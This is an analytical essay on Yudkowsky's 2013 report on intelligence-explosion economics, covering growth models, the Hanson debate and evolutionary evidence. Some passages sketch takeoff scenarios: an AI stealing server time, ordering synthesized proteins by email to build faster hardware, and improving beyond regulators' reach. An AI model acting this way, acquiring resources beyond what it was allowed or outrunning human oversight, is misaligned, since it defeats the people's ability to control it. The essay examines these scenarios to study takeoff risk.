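# Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" as a method for forecasting AI takeoff

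## The argument over an intelligence explosion before 2013

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is a technical report by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. It examines a feedback loop in which an AI that can do the work of AI developers uses its thinking to improve itself or its successors. Yudkowsky asks how much additional thinking ability this effort produces, which he calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He does not claim to know how large these returns are. He proposes that people with a view on the matter write it down as growth curves, functions that relate cumulative investment to output, so that historical evidence could rule some of them out. He leaves the modelling as an open problem.

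The size of the returns affects the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. A takeoff is hard if it goes too fast for people to respond, and soft if it is gradual. In a soft takeoff, governments and companies can change the rules as early systems cause problems, but in a hard one they have to rely almost entirely on the safeguards in place when it starts. In the fast case that Yudkowsky sketches, an AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on other people's servers, without waiting for a new chip factory. He adds that this need not end badly, since he thinks the outcome depends on the AI's goals.

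### Good's argument and the missing quantity

The idea is much older than Yudkowsky's report. Alan Turing guessed in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, proposed a mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

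Good did not specify how much each machine would improve on the last. Every machine in the series could design a slightly better successor, and the series could still level off just above the human level. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can then build one that is 10% more intelligent again.

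The outcome depends heavily on whether the proportional gain stays constant from one generation to the next. If every generation gains 10%, the forty-ninth machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as whoever began the series, and Chalmers uses a hundredfold increase as a stand-in for superintelligence. If instead the first generation gains 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, which is Chalmers's example of how the thesis might fail, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow.

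Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. He replied briefly that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what gets designed. Turing, for example, designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This is suggestive, but it compares two humans at a single task, and the argument requires the gain to survive from one generation to the next, dozens of times over. The philosopher David Thorstad later pressed the objection. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, the number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. That seems right about hardware, but Chalmers considered software the bigger bottleneck, and transistor counts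 are little evidence of the returns to better algorithms.

The meaning of the 10% also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He restricts it to scales that fit people's intuitive sense of intelligence. He also offers a version that avoids the concept of intelligence, in which one picks an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and asks which other abilities rise along with it.

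### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

The thesis fixes how much each generation gains and is silent on how long a generation takes. For the speed of takeoff one needs both, and the usual shorthand is a single equation. Let A be the ability of the AI, and let its rate of improvement depend on the ability it already has:

dA/dt = A^p

Nearly all of the dispute is about the value of the exponent p. Suppose ability, A, starts at 1 and grows for ten units of time. If p = 0, ability plays no part in its own improvement, so growth is linear and A reaches 11. If p = 1/2, A reaches 36. If p = 1, growth is exponential, with A doubling at fixed intervals, and A reaches about 22,000. If p = 1.1, A becomes infinite. For any p above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and A becomes infinite after a finite time, which is 1/(p − 1) from this starting point. If p = 2, the first doubling takes half a unit of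 time, the second a quarter, and the third an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit inside one unit.

If machines improve by a steady 10% per generation and each generation takes equally long, growth is exponential. It becomes hyperbolic if better machines also finish the next design sooner. Chalmers describes such a "speed explosion", following a 1985 paper by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of work, and computers do the work. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months, and the whole sequence ends within four years.

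"Diminishing returns" can mean two different things here. With p between 0 and 1, ability grows without limit while its percentage growth rate falls. At p = 1/2, for example, an AI a hundred times as able improves at a tenth of the original percentage rate. In Chalmers's halving series, ability has a ceiling, and only this kind of diminishing returns rules out very capable machines in the long run.

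Nobody expects growth to actually become infinite. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compares the infinities in growth models to the singularities in theories of gravity, which mark where a theory stops applying but are no reason to discard it. He noticed that economists tended to choose equations that could not explode, because they considered infinite knowledge in finite time absurd. He thought this a poor reason, since a model only has to hold for a while. He also shows that a small change in an equation can determine whether growth reaches infinity. Multiplying exponential growth by a term that rises with the logarithm of A gives very fast growth that always stays finite, but squaring the logarithm makes the curve reach infinity.

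### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange ("foom" is slang for a hard takeoff). Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that its impact and risk would be almost without precedent. Hanson even expected growth at a pace most economists would find absurd, but he expected it across the whole economy, while Yudkowsky expected one project to pull far ahead of everyone else.

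Hanson based his forecast on very long-run history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a few exponential curves, each dominant until a faster one displaced it. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy credits him as the first to look at output, rather than population, over such a long period. He also tried a hyperbola, but it fitted much worse, with an average error of 10% against under 2% for the exponentials, and it went to infinity in 2004. His preferred model, in a revision of May 2000, has three modes of output growth, with the earlier growth of animal brains added for comparison.

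| Growth mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings it brought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

Each mode grew roughly 140 to 250 times as fast as the one before it. In the industrial mode, the world economy doubles every 6.3 years. If the next mode sped up by the same ratios, the economy would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

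Other estimates attributed to Hanson differ. In the message announcing the work, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he gave a doubling time of between one month and four years. The 2000 revision includes a second model, a plain sum of four exponentials, which yields 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The longer times arise because this model splits the industrial revolution into two smaller steps, one of which Hanson found difficult to interpret. The abstract of another version, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, gives "days, not years". By June 2008 he had settled on "a week to a month", the range he gave in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* and in a blog post that month, which Yudkowsky quotes in the debate. Yudkowsky's own report, citing a 1998 paper, gives between a month and a year.

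Hanson's 2008 estimate that the economy would double every week to month does not quite follow from the numbers printed beside it. He has the economy doubling every 15 years and then speeding up by 60 to 250 times, which gives a doubling time of about three weeks to three months. Getting a week to a month requires a starting doubling time of something like the 6.3 years in the earlier paper.

It would be a mistake to rely heavily on any of these forecasts, because they extrapolate from only three transitions, one of which is a change from growth in brain size to growth in output. Hanson tested both models by refitting them to data up to 1900 and using them to predict twentieth-century growth. World output grew 37-fold, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold growth and the other predicted 35-fold. The preferred model estimated the industrial doubling time almost exactly but missed the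 date of the transition by about forty years, so he concluded that growth rates were more trustworthy than timing. During the debate, he put the chance that the series would *not* continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. The dispute over the "outside view", which Yudkowsky discussed at length in 2013, is about whether past transitions are any guide at all to a new kind of event.

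Hanson's proposed mechanism was brain emulation, software copied from a scanned human brain. In the IEEE Spectrum article he argues that improving one part of a large system brings ever smaller gains to the whole. Even radical nanotechnology would mostly make manufacturing capital cheaper, and that capital is less than a tenth of the American economy. He argues that only something that relieved the shortage of human labour could speed up everything at once. The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars to build, but the first copy might cost only millions and the millionth perhaps thousands or less. This mechanism does not require a machine smarter than a person, and Hanson says explicitly that his forecast does not depend on how fast machine intelligence improves. His explosion is therefore a different event from Good's, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

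Hanson argues against the lone-project scenario with a parable and a historical case. In the parable, an imaginary company called UberTool makes tools that improve one another so well that it plans to keep them secret until it can take over most industries. The historical case is Douglas Engelbart, inventor of the computer mouse, who saw as early as 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and led a skilled team that did so. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals in 1968, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson concludes that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and he asks why a self-improving AI should be an exception.

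Yudkowsky found the comparison flabbergasting. Engelbart's team improved their tools but not the brains using them. He thought this had been true throughout history, with science building on earlier science while the human brains doing the work stayed the same. An AI able to redesign itself down to its machine code would remove that fixed part. He illustrated the difference with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow, whose progress is linear at constant speed but becomes exponential if the speed is proportional to the distance already covered. (In the notation above, p goes from 0 to 1.) He argued that if any reasonable curves that fit the history of evolution and human invention had their output fed back into their input, the result would be either flat or "FOOM", depending on whether the AI started below or above some threshold.

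This is a strong argument against the Engelbart comparison, and Hanson never quite shows that a team with better computer mice is the same sort of thing as a mind with better algorithms. But it is weak as a forecast. The wheelbarrow example shows that feedback changes the shape of a curve, but not how strong the feedback would be, where the threshold lies, or whether the gains would stay inside one project. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky was using abstractions of his own, when economists already study which innovations raise growth rates using concepts that thousands of researchers have tested. He put the chance of a single hand-coded AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and read Yudkowsky as putting it above 10%.

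### What Sandberg's survey found

When Hanson and Yudkowsky met in Oxford, Hanson suggested using production functions, the equations economists use to relate inputs to output, and checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted recorded growth curves. Yudkowsky admitted in the debate that he had never thought of getting numbers out of the theory, a remark that looks important in hindsight.

Hardly anyone else had either. Sandberg reviewed the existing models of radical technological change and found many in which growth is explosive. In the economist Michael Kremer's model, a larger population has more inventors, whose inventions support a larger population, and growth becomes infinite in a finite time. Sandberg's most solid finding was that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth, and he thought cheaply copyable minds would probably do so too. Solomonoff's 1985 model comes closest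 to Good's idea. AIs join the community of computer scientists and help make computing cheaper, so the same money buys more AIs. If the machines start at roughly human level, growth becomes infinite in under five years, and cutting the spending on AI a hundredfold only delays this to about twenty-one. But the growth is in the effective size of the research community. The model has no term for researchers who are smarter than their predecessors and can therefore design something smarter still.

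Models of the loop Good described were almost entirely absent, and Sandberg called modelling it perhaps the most important and hardest problem in the field. It seemed to require some understanding of minds above the human level, or at least a way to bound their abilities and growth rates. He also doubted that long-run data on technology and population could settle the matter, because fitting a curve to them presupposes a process already under way. Yudkowsky quotes the passage about the missing models on the second page of his report and tries to fill the gap. He opens with an illustration from nuclear physics, the multiplication factor k, and uses evidence that Hanson's output series leaves out, such as the evolution of human ancestors and the progress of chess programs.

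## What the 2013 report proposed

### The nuclear pile and k

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces this way. If k is below 1, every chain of fissions dies out. One stray neutron leads, on average, to a total of ten neutrons, including itself, when k = 0.9, and to a hundred when k = 0.99. If k is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially until something stops it.

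Yudkowsky takes his example from the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in a rackets court at the University of Chicago in December 1942. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks. His team held the pile back with cadmium-coated rods, which absorb neutrons, and then drew one rod out a few inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron count rose and levelled off. Before the last pull, of twelve inches, Fermi announced that the count would keep climbing this time. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down twenty-eight minutes later.

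At that point k was 1.0006. At this value the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,150 rounds of fission, so the doubling time depends on how long a round lasts. About 0.6% of the neutrons come late, from the decay of fission products. Without them k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so the count could grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this and moved the rod accordingly. Someone who knew only the graph of past neutron counts and kept adding bricks to see what happened would have had no reason to expect the change.

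For AI, k is how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, and points out that nobody understands thinking as well as Fermi understood uranium. A rational agent also looks for a way around whatever is blocking it, whereas a pile of bricks does not resist the cadmium rod. The title refers to microeconomics because economists routinely study agents that seek the best return on their resources.

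Yudkowsky sketches three scenarios. In the first, k is well below 1 and the result is an "intelligence fizzle". The argument is that most problems require a search through exponentially many possibilities, so performance rises only with the logarithm of the effort. Suppose an AI puts a million units of work into improving itself and gets back the natural logarithm of that, 13.8 units. Reinvesting the 13.8 adds about 0.00001 of a unit, so the process practically stops. Engineers in this scenario can build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of these machines achieve only a little more than one does, and human workers cost less. Chip makers lose interest in faster chips, and life continues much as before for centuries.

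A k slightly above 1 gives "intelligence combustion", a view Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. On this view, the world economy reinvests its discoveries and has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, and it is not obvious why replacing neurons with silicon should change that. A single AI adds little to an economy of seven billion people. Growth therefore speeds up gradually and everywhere, eventually reaching roughly the doubling times Hanson forecast, and people have some chance to react.

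An intelligence explosion proper needs a k far above 1 and quick reinvestment. Yudkowsky repeats his point from the debate that human growth rates are a poor guide because people could never reinvest in their own brains. He also appeals to the pace of human evolution. By the time an AI had used up the gains from better software and from rented or stolen computing power, it might predict how proteins fold. It could then email DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which delivered within 72 hours, and use the resulting proteins to build molecular machinery and much faster processors.

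The speed of reinvestment matters as much here as it did in the Chicago pile. An investment that multiplies its value by 1.001 every hour grows about 6,300-fold in a year if the gains can be reinvested immediately, far more than one that returns a hundredfold after a year. This is why Yudkowsky expects an AI to work on its code before it builds any chip factories. The comparison assumes that the small gains continue. The hourly investment takes 192 days to reach a hundredfold, and if improvements to the code run out before then, the slower investment is worth more at the end of the year. Yudkowsky accepts that code changes must eventually reach a limit. His scenario requires that limit to lie above the level at which the AI can solve problems like protein folding.

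Another difficulty with k is that improvements in intelligence are harder to count than neutrons. Yudkowsky usually defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", roughly the ability to hit narrow targets in many fields without much computation. But he doubts that this is the right quantity for growth curves, since it corresponds to little that anyone has measured. He prefers to point at the phenomenon and define it later, as an early scientist asking why fire is hot might point at a fire. That is a sensible way to begin an inquiry, but it leaves k without a unit, so anyone who tries to draw the curve faces Chalmers's problem about scales again.

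Yudkowsky also sets aside regulation, monitoring and AIs that prefer to improve slowly. He asks how fast an agent could improve if it tried as hard as it could and met only the obstacles that already exist. Otherwise, he says, the argument becomes circular. Someone can dismiss an explosion on the grounds that regulators would prevent it, then dismiss the possibility that regulation fails on the grounds that an explosion is impossible.

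### Measured trends and their causes

Historical examples fit each of these scenarios. Exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only steady gains in rating. Intel's spending on research and factories has grown exponentially, and the power of its chips has grown exponentially at a faster rate. The number of scientific papers also grows exponentially, while progress in many fields may be roughly constant (Yudkowsky calls himself a "true cynic" on this point). Yudkowsky argues that all these facts are true at once, so they must describe different parts of one larger relationship between kinds of investment and kinds of output. He wants a causal model that reproduces all of them, rather than a forecast that picks one and assumes AI will behave the same way.

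Hanson's complaint about untested abstractions applies to this sort of model-building too. He thought it "way too easy" to generate new abstractions, and for the distant future he would rely only on those that had already proved useful on nearby things people know well. He also appealed to the outside view, forecasting from the record of similar past cases and ignoring the details of the present one. The evidence for it comes from psychology. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky 2010) describes an experiment in which people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, and they would have predicted better by asking when they had finished the previous year.

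Yudkowsky answers with an argument from macroeconomics. Economists had measured the Phillips curve, a trade-off between unemployment and inflation, while the Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Federal Reserve stopped restraining inflation in order to lower unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the curve shifted. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas drew the general lesson, now known as the Lucas critique, that a trend can break when its causes change. A forecast of a new policy's effects should therefore rest on microfoundations, meaning the underlying preferences, technology and constraints that stay the same when the policy changes.

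The farming and industrial growth rates in Hanson's series both came from people whose brains hardly changed, so on this argument neither rate need hold once different minds arrive. An earlier post from the debate, *The Weak Inside View* (Yudkowsky 2008), shows the limits of the claim more clearly. Yudkowsky accepted extending Moore's law from 2008 to 2015, because the same kind of engineers would be doing the work, but objected to extending it past the point where the engineers think a million times faster. Even there he drew only the loose conclusion that progress should speed up. He also admitted that he could hardly think of a historical case in which someone had tested this kind of causal reasoning against a plain extrapolation. Extrapolation failed for the Phillips curve, but that is weak evidence that loose causal reasoning can predict which way a trend will change.

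Yudkowsky's other complaint is that people who take the outside view each choose a different comparison. Hanson compares advanced AI to the arrival of farming and industry, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil compares it to Moore's law. One online commenter grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis". He says that if he had to choose, he would compare AI to the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design, and conclude that expecting more of the same looks foolish. The outside view worked in the shopping experiments because this Christmas is about as similar to past Christmases as they are to one another, whereas self-improving AI is much less similar to farming.

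This seems right, and it counts against Hanson's forecast more than against his general caution. In the comments under the 2010 post, Hanson replied that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that it matters how well grounded the abstractions are. Yudkowsky suggested listing the historical events without labels and seeing how much they imply about AI. He thought this made the inference from farming to self-improving AI look weak. Hanson then proposed that they compare abstractions openly, and asked him to look at the track record of other people who had tried to use "intelligence" and "self-improving" as abstractions.

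They also disagreed about what a simple model implies. Hanson's formal model of an economy of brain emulations allowed for more minds, but not for faster, larger or better-designed ones. Yudkowsky took this to imply that the returns on speed, size and design were low. Hanson replied to a draft that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean thinking it negligible, and that hardly any model can include everything important. Yudkowsky accepted this, but said that the omitted factors all increase growth, so the estimate would predictably be too low. That holds only if the model omits nothing that slows growth, such as the time experiments take.

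Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and that curves nobody can observe directly leave a lot of room for error. He denies that this makes reference classes a good solution, but the difficulty is a serious weakness of the method he then proposes.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

The two approaches differ most clearly over Moore's law, which Yudkowsky treats as a doubling of computing speed every 18 months. Kurzweil had a chart on which a single trend line passed the point where $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain and continued to the point where it buys that of a billion. When they met, Yudkowsky asked him whether the trend would continue unchanged once such minds existed. Kurzweil answered, off the cuff, that it would continue because of machine superintelligence. Yudkowsky thinks this gets the causes backwards, because the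 18 months reflect how quickly human engineers solve problems of a certain difficulty, and faster engineers should solve them sooner.

If the researchers run on the chips they design, the result is Chalmers's speed explosion with a shorter first step. Computing speed doubles after 18 months, then after another 9, then another 4.5, and so on. These intervals sum to 36 months, at which point speed is infinite.

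The same argument works in continuous form. Let t be calendar time and s subjective time, the amount of thinking the researchers have done. If computing speed grows as e^s, and the researchers think at that speed, then

ds/dt = e^s

The solution is s = −log(c − t), where c is a constant that depends on the starting point. Computing speed is e^s, which is 1/(c − t), so it becomes infinite when t reaches c. This is dA/dt = A^p again, with p = 2 and A as computing speed. If the doubling time starts at 18 months, c is about 26 months. The stepwise version takes 36 months to reach that point because its researchers speed up only after each full doubling.

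Yudkowsky concludes only that chips would improve much faster than they do with human researchers. He does not present this curve as a forecast. Growth might stop following it well before reaching any physical limit, and he notes that designing chips also takes instruments and equipment, which do not speed up just because the designers think faster. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who denies the qualitative conclusion. He argues that a smooth difficulty curve steep enough to prevent an explosion would also imply, wrongly, that human engineers could not have kept up exponential progress. To avoid that implication, a denier would have to claim that chip design becomes much harder just when AIs take it over, which would be a strange coincidence.

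This last argument wrongly assumes that humans achieved exponential progress with a constant research effort. Yudkowsky's own remark about Intel's spending shows that the effort was not constant. An industry that keeps adding researchers can sustain exponential progress even if the problems get steadily harder. In that case, running the researchers on the chips they design may or may not cause an intelligence explosion.

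### Three steps towards a model

Yudkowsky first proposes turning one person's position at a time into growth curves precise enough to calculate their consequences. Each position must also specify which past observations rule out which curves, and what it assumes about how regular the curves are. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion to fizzle out, for example, would have to commit to a logarithmic curve and then explain how a human brain only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's achieves so much more. This step can expose absurdities in a position, but it doesn't settle anything about AI.

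The second step is to combine the positions in a common model, without yet judging which is right. The model would include a large table of which assumptions lead to which outcomes and which observations count against them. The Moore's law example is simple enough to show what such a table might contain.

| How chip speed depends on cumulative research | What history should show as research grows exponentially | Result if a fixed number of researchers run on the chips |
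|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | Speed rises only linearly | Speed creeps up, ever more slowly |
| Power of 2/3 | Speed doubles twice for every three doublings of research | Speed grows without limit, at a falling percentage rate |
| Power of 2 | Speed doubles twice for every doubling of research | Speed becomes infinite in finite time |
| Exponential | Speed rises faster than exponentially | Speed becomes infinite in finite time |

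Yudkowsky reports that chip power grew exponentially and outpaced Intel's spending. If so, this rules out the logarithm and the power of 2/3, but also the exponential, which his own worked example assumes. A power somewhat above 1 still fits and gives an explosion, so his conclusion holds, but it now depends on a measurement that people can check. They could ask whether Intel's spending is a fair proxy for all chip research, or which measure of speed to use, given that the trend in single-processor speed broke down in 2004.

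In the third and much more ambitious step, the modeller starts with a range of possible curves broad enough to include something like the truth, and gives each a prior, an initial probability that is higher for simpler and more regular curves. Historical evidence then raises or lowers these probabilities, and the forecast is an average over the curves that remain. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from choosing the single best-fitting curve, which would require far more knowledge than the modeller has. For example, nobody knows exactly how hard it was for evolution to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, and the range of the forecast should reflect that uncertainty. He also wants the modeller to vary the assumptions to see how much the answers change, and to delete parts of the model to check whether the rest can predict them.

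Yudkowsky expected even a good version of this to yield only a handful of yes-or-no answers, not precise growth rates. He thought one answer would be that a hard takeoff happens, because history seemed to him to rule out most regular curves that don't produce one. He reached this third-step conclusion before doing the first step, and was fairly open about that. He wrote that if a trustworthy-looking model predicted no hard takeoff, he would probably expect to find a mistake in it, though he would try to examine the parts he agreed with just as hard. He also said he would trust a complicated model more if a simple version of its argument gave much the same answer. This is a reasonable guard against overfitting, but it also favours the conclusion he already held, since the simple version of that argument ("Smart minds build even smarter minds") leads to the same place.

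### Which questions the model could answer

Yudkowsky thought research had the best chance of being useful on three questions. The first was how steep the curve of self-improvement is near the human level, which determines whether the world has time to react once human-level AI is obvious. The second was whether early growth is smooth or jerky. If it is jerky, a system improving slowly today may not be safe to leave running. The third was whether an AI less capable than a human could start an intelligence explosion because it can modify itself more easily than people can. This question bears on how early to start worrying, though he had no particular idea how to answer it.

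Yudkowsky already had opinions on some other questions, but thought a formal argument would help persuade outsiders or reveal a weakness in his views. These questions included whether human intelligence is close to the limit of what is possible, and whether Good's intelligence explosion would reach strong superintelligence before it stalled. He also listed a question he was somewhat uncertain about, and on which he and Hanson mainly disagreed: whether the explosion would happen inside one AI or across the world economy.

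Yudkowsky had little hope of learning when AI would arrive, although everyone at MIRI would have loved to know. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated how much computing power it would take to match the brain. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, several years earlier than he predicted, but no human-level AI appeared. Even if Moore's law were perfectly regular, the hardware and software requirements would still be uncertain. Yudkowsky's median date was forty-five years earlier than that of Carl Shulman, who was working with him on the question, and neither thought he could name the decade. Yudkowsky was also doubtful about learning what an AI looks like just before it takes off, or how the value of smarter researchers to a project compares with that of a thousand times the computing power.

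Yudkowsky thinks a well-supported "nobody knows" would still be useful, because it counts against any forecast that requires a quantity to fall in a narrow range. Suppose the length of a takeoff could be anywhere in a millionfold range, with each tenfold step equally likely. The chance that it falls within a factor of three of any particular value is then at most about 16%, so a plan that works only for takeoffs of about that length will probably fail.

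MIRI's announcement, *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013), presented the subject of the 93-page report as one of the open problems in its research programme. Yudkowsky estimated that all three steps would take a PhD thesis or a funded team, and that even the first would be difficult. Anyone taking on the work would need some mathematical economics, experience of what goes wrong when a model has too many parameters, and an awareness of their own biases, including a bias towards neutral or uncertain results, but familiarity with MIRI's own writings was not a listed requirement. In a post introducing the report, Yudkowsky said he hoped economists would take up the problem, and MIRI set up a small private mailing list for those who did.

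## The evidence for a hard takeoff and the objections to it

More than half of the 2013 report informally defends a hard takeoff, without drawing the growth curves Yudkowsky asks for elsewhere. He relies most on an argument about evolution. Natural selection is slow and has no foresight, yet it kept getting good returns from improving the brains of human ancestors. He argues that an AI improving itself should do better, because every gain also makes the improver smarter.

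### The evolutionary record

If brains had become much harder to improve as they got better, each step should have taken far longer than the one before. But it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and only 1.8 million from there to *Homo sapiens*. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, since the species are convenient labels and the second step may have been a much smaller improvement. Yudkowsky raises this objection himself and answers that brain size, tools, campfires and the shape of the throat (a sign of speech) all seem to have changed at a steady or slightly rising rate. He also argues that if returns had fallen off sharply, other species should have nearly caught up with humans. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none has taken over by having far better poison than the rest.

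Returns could still have diminished despite steady progress if selection for intelligence grew stronger over time, which Yudkowsky thinks almost certainly happened. But population genetics limits how much this can explain. Carriers of a mutation with fitness advantage s leave 1 + s times as many offspring as average. A single new copy has a probability of about 2s of spreading to the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. With N = 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations to do so, while one with a 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and takes about 8,750 generations.

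At 25 years per generation, about 72,000 generations separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. That is enough time for about 82 such mutations to spread one after another at the larger advantage, but only 8 at the smaller. Many mutations can spread at the same time, but one that helps only in combination with another provides little benefit until the other is common. So if the fitness gain from each improvement had shrunk drastically, brains would more or less have stopped evolving.

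But this limits fitness, which is not the same as intelligence. If everyone prefers slightly cleverer mates, a tiny cognitive gain can bring many extra children. Yudkowsky concedes that this would make evolution a worse guide to AI, since an AI gets no disproportionate reward for predicting protein folding slightly better. He thinks it takes a "baroque interpretation" to find diminishing returns in the evolutionary record. That seems too strong, because he also argues that early humans competed largely through their brains.

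Yudkowsky's argument about brain size is more original, and in his announcement he singled it out as an idea that would be new to readers. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, selection would favor using less energy, and brains would shrink. Human brains instead grew to around four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He infers that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable, much as more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

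This counts against any model in which each cognitive gain needs exponentially more hardware, but it does not show how much a larger brain adds to intelligence. Brains might also have grown because cooking made energy easier to get, and because a growing stock of tools and customs may have given a larger brain more to learn.

Another worry is that only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study the record, so the whole process may have been wildly improbable and humans see only the lucky case. Yudkowsky replies with a result of Hanson's, which he illustrates with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes longer than five hours on average. The few who succeed will tend to have spent similar amounts of time on every lock, however much the locks differ in difficulty. By the same reasoning, hard steps in evolution should be spread across the Earth's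 history, so one is unlikely to fall within the few million years from *Australopithecus* to modern humans. This answers the worry for that period, though an improbable step may have occurred earlier.

### Language and culture as a one-time gain

Humans' far larger population and ability to talk to one another may partly explain why they have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees have not. Perhaps most of the human advantage came from passing the point at which knowledge began to accumulate, which a species can do only once. If so, an increase in intelligence beyond the human level as large as the gap between chimpanzees and humans might bring a much smaller benefit.

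Yudkowsky argues both sides of whether AIs would gain much by sharing knowledge better than humans do, in replies nested five levels deep. If animals pass on none of what they learn and humans pass on 1%, that first 1% might bring most of the gain. A thousand humans could then outdo a hundred million animals, while a thousand AIs that shared everything might still lose to a hundred million humans. He replies that the printing press seems to have brought large gains long after speech and writing, and that AIs could copy whole skills from one to another, which people cannot do. He also doubts that a species as young as ours is 99% of the way past any such threshold, rather than 10% or 0.03%.

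Yudkowsky also admits that growth records can hardly confirm or refute a one-time gain. This concession matters more than he suggests, because his method depends on using history to rule out some of the curves.

Hanson argues in *The Age of Em*, his book on brain emulations, that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture, which needs only a modest difference in brains if there is a threshold. Muehlhauser (2016) reprints the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016) cites Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* for the same view. Hanson allows that a large community of AIs might advance quickly through something like cultural evolution. But he points out that computers have long been able to share knowledge easily, although for most of that time they had few general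 skills to share.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that evolution was not selecting apes for technology, so chimpanzees' failure to invent any is poor evidence about what a slightly simpler brain could do if it were optimised for the job. AI developers do select for useful abilities, so Christiano expected weaker but valuable systems to come first. Yudkowsky replied in their 2021 discussions that evolution had not selected humans for technology either. It had selected them for things like chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, and the same brains were general enough to build nuclear power stations.

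Yudkowsky's reply is a good argument that abilities can carry over to fields nobody trained for, but a weaker one that the transition will be sudden for people who are trying to produce those abilities and testing for them all along. On that narrower point, the evidence so far supports Christiano, since companies sold several generations of weaker language models before the current ones.

The evolutionary argument also assumes that engineers find roughly the same steps hard as evolution did. Yudkowsky expects engineering to be easier throughout, because people can plan designs that evolution almost never reaches, such as freely rotating wheels. He says he would be astonished if it took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and ninety more to reach *Homo sapiens*, because the two brains have nearly everything in common. If that happened, he would conclude that the first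 AI had matched *Homo erectus* without working anything like it. AI took a very different route from evolution. Language models could write essays and computer programs before robots could get around as well as a mouse, so the spacing of steps in the fossil record is a weak guide to their spacing in AI.

### Better minds, faster minds and more minds

Suppose a project has a fixed amount of computing power and can spend it on more minds, larger ones, faster ones or better-designed ones. Yudkowsky ranks the returns like this:

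quantity < (size, speed) < quality

This ranking lies behind his complaint that Hanson's model of brain emulations adds only copies.

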